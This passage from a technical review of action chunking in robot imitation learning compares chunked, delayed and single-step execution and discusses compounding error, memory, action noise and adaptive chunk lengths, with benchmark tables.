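After k actions, the drift has grown by a factor of about k + 1 instead of 2ᵏ. Over a whole task, the factor is (k + 1)^(T/k) instead of 2ᵀ. For T = 40 and k = 10, that is 11⁴ = 14,641 compared with about 10¹². Even the smaller factor is too large for a useful guarantee, but the comparison shows how using an older observation helps. Earlier states have usually drifted less, so the policy acts on a more familiar input.

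The same bound holds for a *delayed policy*, which receives a new observation at every step but acts on one from k steps earlier. A chunked policy becomes a delayed one if, at each step, it executes the action it predicted for that step k steps earlier. A delay of two steps is enough to keep the mistaken learner stable in both systems above.

The bound requires the policy to predict the expert's later actions accurately from the old observation. On LIBERO-90, the human operators' actions were easier to predict from old observations than from current ones, and easiest from observations ten steps (half a second) old. Lazzati and colleagues explain that this is because human actions depend on the past. For example, operators paused after reaching a drawer handle, before pulling it. An image of the gripper at the handle doesn't show how long the pause has lasted, but an image from before the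 pause helps predict when it will end.

### Delayed policies and implicit ensembling

Lazzati and colleagues trained diffusion policies to predict 20 actions and then used each trained network in several ways. The table gives success rates in percent. Each chunk contains ten actions. The fixed delay is five steps on LIBERO and the better of two or four steps on robomimic. The random delay is drawn anew for every action, between zero and nine steps. In the last column, the robot executes the average of the actions that the last ten predictions contain for the current step.

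| Task | Single step | Chunk | Fixed delay | Random delay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 92.7 |
| LIBERO, long tasks | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 86.0 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 42.2 |
| Transport (two arms) | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 12.2 |

On LIBERO, a fixed delay did about as well as chunking or better, so the policy did not need to execute an unbroken sequence of actions. On Tool Hang, the fixed delay scored more than 20 points lower than chunking, and random delays recovered most of that difference. Three tasks on a real arm showed the same pattern.

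Lazzati and colleagues attribute the gap to *implicit ensembling*. An ensemble is a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel. A network that predicts chunks learns to predict the same action from the current observation, from the one before, and so on, and each prediction has its own errors. A fixed delay uses only one of these predictions and can repeat its errors throughout the run, whereas chunks and random delays use all ten.

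If this explanation is right, a real ensemble should do even better. Lazzati and colleagues trained five networks separately and combined their chunks, which raised success from 75.2% to 87.6% on Tool Hang and from 12.6% to 41.5% on Transport. That makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove that chunking works in the same way. The average in the last column is also an ensemble, and it predicted held-out actions better than the chunks did, but it succeeded in only 42.2% of runs on Tool Hang. Apparently the variation between actions matters in itself, perhaps because it frees a policy that is stuck.

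A simpler effect may contribute to the gap. An expert that halves a deviation at every step makes its largest corrections first. A policy with a delay of four steps always executes the fifth correction, which is 3% of the deviation it observed, and skips the larger ones, while a chunk includes them all. This fits the results on Tool Hang, where success was lower with a delay of four steps (36.1%) than with two (51.6%). It doesn't explain why random delays beat averaging, since both give each delay the same weight.

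The findings also depend on the command rate. At 50 to 60 commands a second, delayed policies could not match chunking unless each "action" was a chunk of five commands.

### Hidden pauses and longer memory

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that chunking mainly compensates for short memory. Most policies see only the last one or two frames, whereas a human expert remembers what has already happened. An operator may align the peg twice and then insert it. A policy that can't tell how often it has aligned the peg may keep aligning until time runs out. If a chunk covers the rest of the alignment and the start of the insertion, the policy moves on to inserting the peg.

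To test this, they trained diffusion policies with two frames of input on four simulated tasks and varied k, the number of actions executed per observation, from 1 to 15. With human demonstrations, success rose and then fell as k increased. With demonstrations from experts whose actions depended only on what the policy could see, success was highest at k = 1 and mostly declined after that.

Scripted and trained experts also behave more regularly than people, which could make them easier to copy. Zeng and colleagues addressed this on one task, in which an arm inserts a table leg and screws it in. When they added hidden waiting times, random detours and repeated alignments to the same scripted expert, the best number of actions to execute per observation again rose above 1.

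They then tested whether compounding error could explain the benefit. If so, reducing that error should help most at k = 1 and make short executed lengths the best choice. With 100 demonstrations from the expert without hidden behavior, k = 4 was best, so compounding error probably mattered. With 200 or more, k = 1 was best. Three rounds of HG-DAgger, with 40 corrections per round, slightly improved the performance of short lengths relative to long ones for this expert, but did not noticeably change their relative performance for the expert with hidden behavior.

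The HG-DAgger test is limited because the corrections came from the same experts. Corrections from the expert with hidden behavior contained the same unexplained pauses and repetitions. The added data reduced missed insertions but not the endless realigning. The result supports the memory explanation, but it doesn't measure how much compounding error remained.

Tests of policies with a longer memory give more direct evidence. On the table-leg task, policies given 16 to 20 frames did best at k = 1 or 2. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best long-memory policy succeeded in 93.2% of runs and the best two-frame policy in 90.6%, but with 500 runs each, that difference could be chance. The change in the best k is more convincing, and it also appeared on a real two-armed robot. The table gives success rates in percent over 20 trials.

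| Task | Frames seen | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking one pill out of a bottle | 2 | 50 | 60 | 75 |
| Shaking one pill out of a bottle | 8 | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| Sliding paper into a small bag | 2 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Sliding paper into a small bag | 8 | 85 | 70 | 55 |

A longer history brings back the risk that the policy will copy its previous action. In one version of a block-pushing task, lengthening the history lowered success substantially, and on the real robot a history of 12 frames did worse than one of 8 at k = 2. Lazzati and colleagues also consider long histories a poor choice when data are scarce.

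### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Across the experiments, chunking helped most when demonstrations were scarce. In Lazzati and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-90, its advantage over single-step execution shrank from 39 points with 10 demonstrations per task to 20 points with 50. Zeng and colleagues found that, for the expert without hidden behavior, the benefit disappeared between 100 and 200 demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues trained on 50 or 100 demonstrations.

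Zhang and colleagues find that errors do not grow with the horizon, while Lazzati and colleagues prove that errors under chunking can still grow like (k + 1)^(T/k). These results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues assume a stable system, which damps deviations within each chunk, whereas Lazzati and colleagues allow deviations to persist. Delayed policies are also consistent with Theorem 1, which shows that long chunks are sufficient but not that they are necessary.

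The experiments conflict more seriously over experts without hidden behavior. Chunking helped Zhang and colleagues' learners on Tool Hang, but Zeng and colleagues found k = 1 best on four other tasks. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Zhang and colleagues used too few demonstrations, or that the Tool Hang expert's success rate of about 70% affected the result. Keeping only the successful runs of such an expert can make its actions appear to depend on more than the current state. Zeng and colleagues did not repeat the Tool Hang experiment, so neither explanation has direct support yet.

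Researchers also disagree about how much human memory matters. For each LIBERO-90 task, Lazzati and colleagues measured how much better an old observation predicts the operator's action than the current one does. This had little relation to how much chunking helped, so they conclude that memory explains only part of the benefit. But their measure uses one old observation at a time, so it could miss a count of repeated movements that the operator keeps in mind. Another result may point the other way. The large pretrained policy π0.5 lost only 1 to 8 points on three LIBERO suites when it executed one action at a time instead of ten, and Lazzati and colleagues suspect that this is partly because pauses had been removed from its training data.

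Compounding error and missing memory probably both help explain why long chunks work, and how much each matters depends on the amount of data and the expert. Neither is a reason to prefer long chunks for a policy with enough data and memory.

### Action noise within a chunk

The drawback of chunking is easiest to see with a policy that makes no errors. Let the arm follow x' = x + u + w, where w is action noise, and let the policy copy an expert that halves the deviation at every step. Each chunk corrects the deviation visible at its start, but the noise added during its k steps accumulates until the next observation. The table gives the deviation at the end of a chunk as a multiple of the noise per step.

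| Executed length k | Independent noise, typical deviation | Constant bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 25 |

A bias of 0.1 mm per command thus leaves the peg 0.2 mm off with k = 1 and 1 mm off with k = 10, which could be enough to miss the hole. Chunking is worthwhile only if it prevents more policy error than the drift it adds. It adds less with absolute position commands, where errors don't accumulate.

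Liu and colleagues demonstrate the trade-off in a small simulation. The expert walks along a line of 11 positions and pauses for five steps in the middle. Each forward move fails with a certain probability. They compare how well policies reproduce the expert's pauses when executing different numbers of actions, k, per observation. Without failures, k = 10 was best and matched the expert's behavior exactly. When 20% of moves failed, k = 5 was best, and when 40% failed, k = 1 was best.

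They also tested a trained policy on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. They added Gaussian noise to the executed actions. The errors persisted over several steps and were larger for larger actions. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Execution | No noise | Noise 1.0 | Noise 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks | 64.0 | 26.9 | 13.0 |
| One action at a time | 48.9 | 38.3 | 29.5 |
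| One action at a time, with Bidirectional Decoding | 54.4 | 45.3 | 31.7 |

Chunked execution had a success rate 15 points higher than single-step execution without noise, but more than 16 points lower at the highest noise level. At that level, chunked execution kept 20% of its noise-free success rate, while single-step execution kept 60%. A benchmark without noise would therefore favor the more fragile method. The test doesn't include the expert, so it can't show how much of the remaining loss was avoidable.

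Bidirectional Decoding is designed to combine the consistency of chunks with frequent feedback. At every step, the policy samples several chunks, and the algorithm ranks them higher if they resemble the previously chosen chunk, and if they are close to other samples from the trained policy and far from those of an early, poorly trained version. The robot executes only the first action of the selected chunk. This improved single-step execution at every noise level, but by only 2 points at the highest, and doubled the computing time.

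Frequent observation can matter even without added noise. In Zeng and colleagues' table-leg task, policies that executed many actions per observation failed mostly by missing the socket or because the table top slid away during screwing. These failures became rare when the policy executed only a few actions per observation and could adjust its aim.

### Adapting the executed length

The best length k depends on the policy as well as the noise. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, tested versions of π0.5 on a real arm that picked cubes from a conveyor belt. The policy did best with k = 5 after 1,000 training steps and with k = 15 after 5,000. The longer-trained policy barely moved the arm at the start of each chunk. When it replanned early, the scene had hardly changed, so it predicted another slow start and the arm stayed nearly still.

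Computing time also limits how often a robot can usefully replan. If the arm stands still while the policy computes, shorter chunks mean more pauses during which the object keeps moving. With k = 10, policies that computed the next chunk during motion succeeded in 60% to 75% of trials, while those that made the arm wait succeeded in 20%. These comparisons used few trials.

Since no fixed length suits every moment, several methods choose k for each chunk. One samples several chunks and stops early where the predicted actions are uncertain. In Li and colleagues' tests, it never beat the best fixed length. They explain that uncertainty is high when several actions are equally good, even though a new image would not help the policy choose between them, and low when a confident policy is about to miss a moving object. Drawing the extra samples also delays the next chunk.

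Other methods use different signals:

- *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) estimates the useful length from the attention between actions inside the network. It beat a rule that stops when consecutive actions differ by more than a threshold. That rule was very sensitive to its setting. On one task, success ranged from 32% to 60% depending on the threshold.
- *ChunkTrust* (2026) examines how the network forms the chunk and whether the chunk fits the actions already executed.
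- *Continue or Replan?* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small additional policy that selects the length.
- *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) predicts where the first part of a chunk would lead and checks whether the task could still succeed from there.

These four methods choose each chunk's length before the robot executes it. They can shorten chunks in situations that look risky, but they can't respond to a push that comes three actions into the chunk, because that requires observations during execution. Some systems compare incoming images with predicted ones during the chunk and replan when the two keep diverging, so they still need some time to notice a disturbance.
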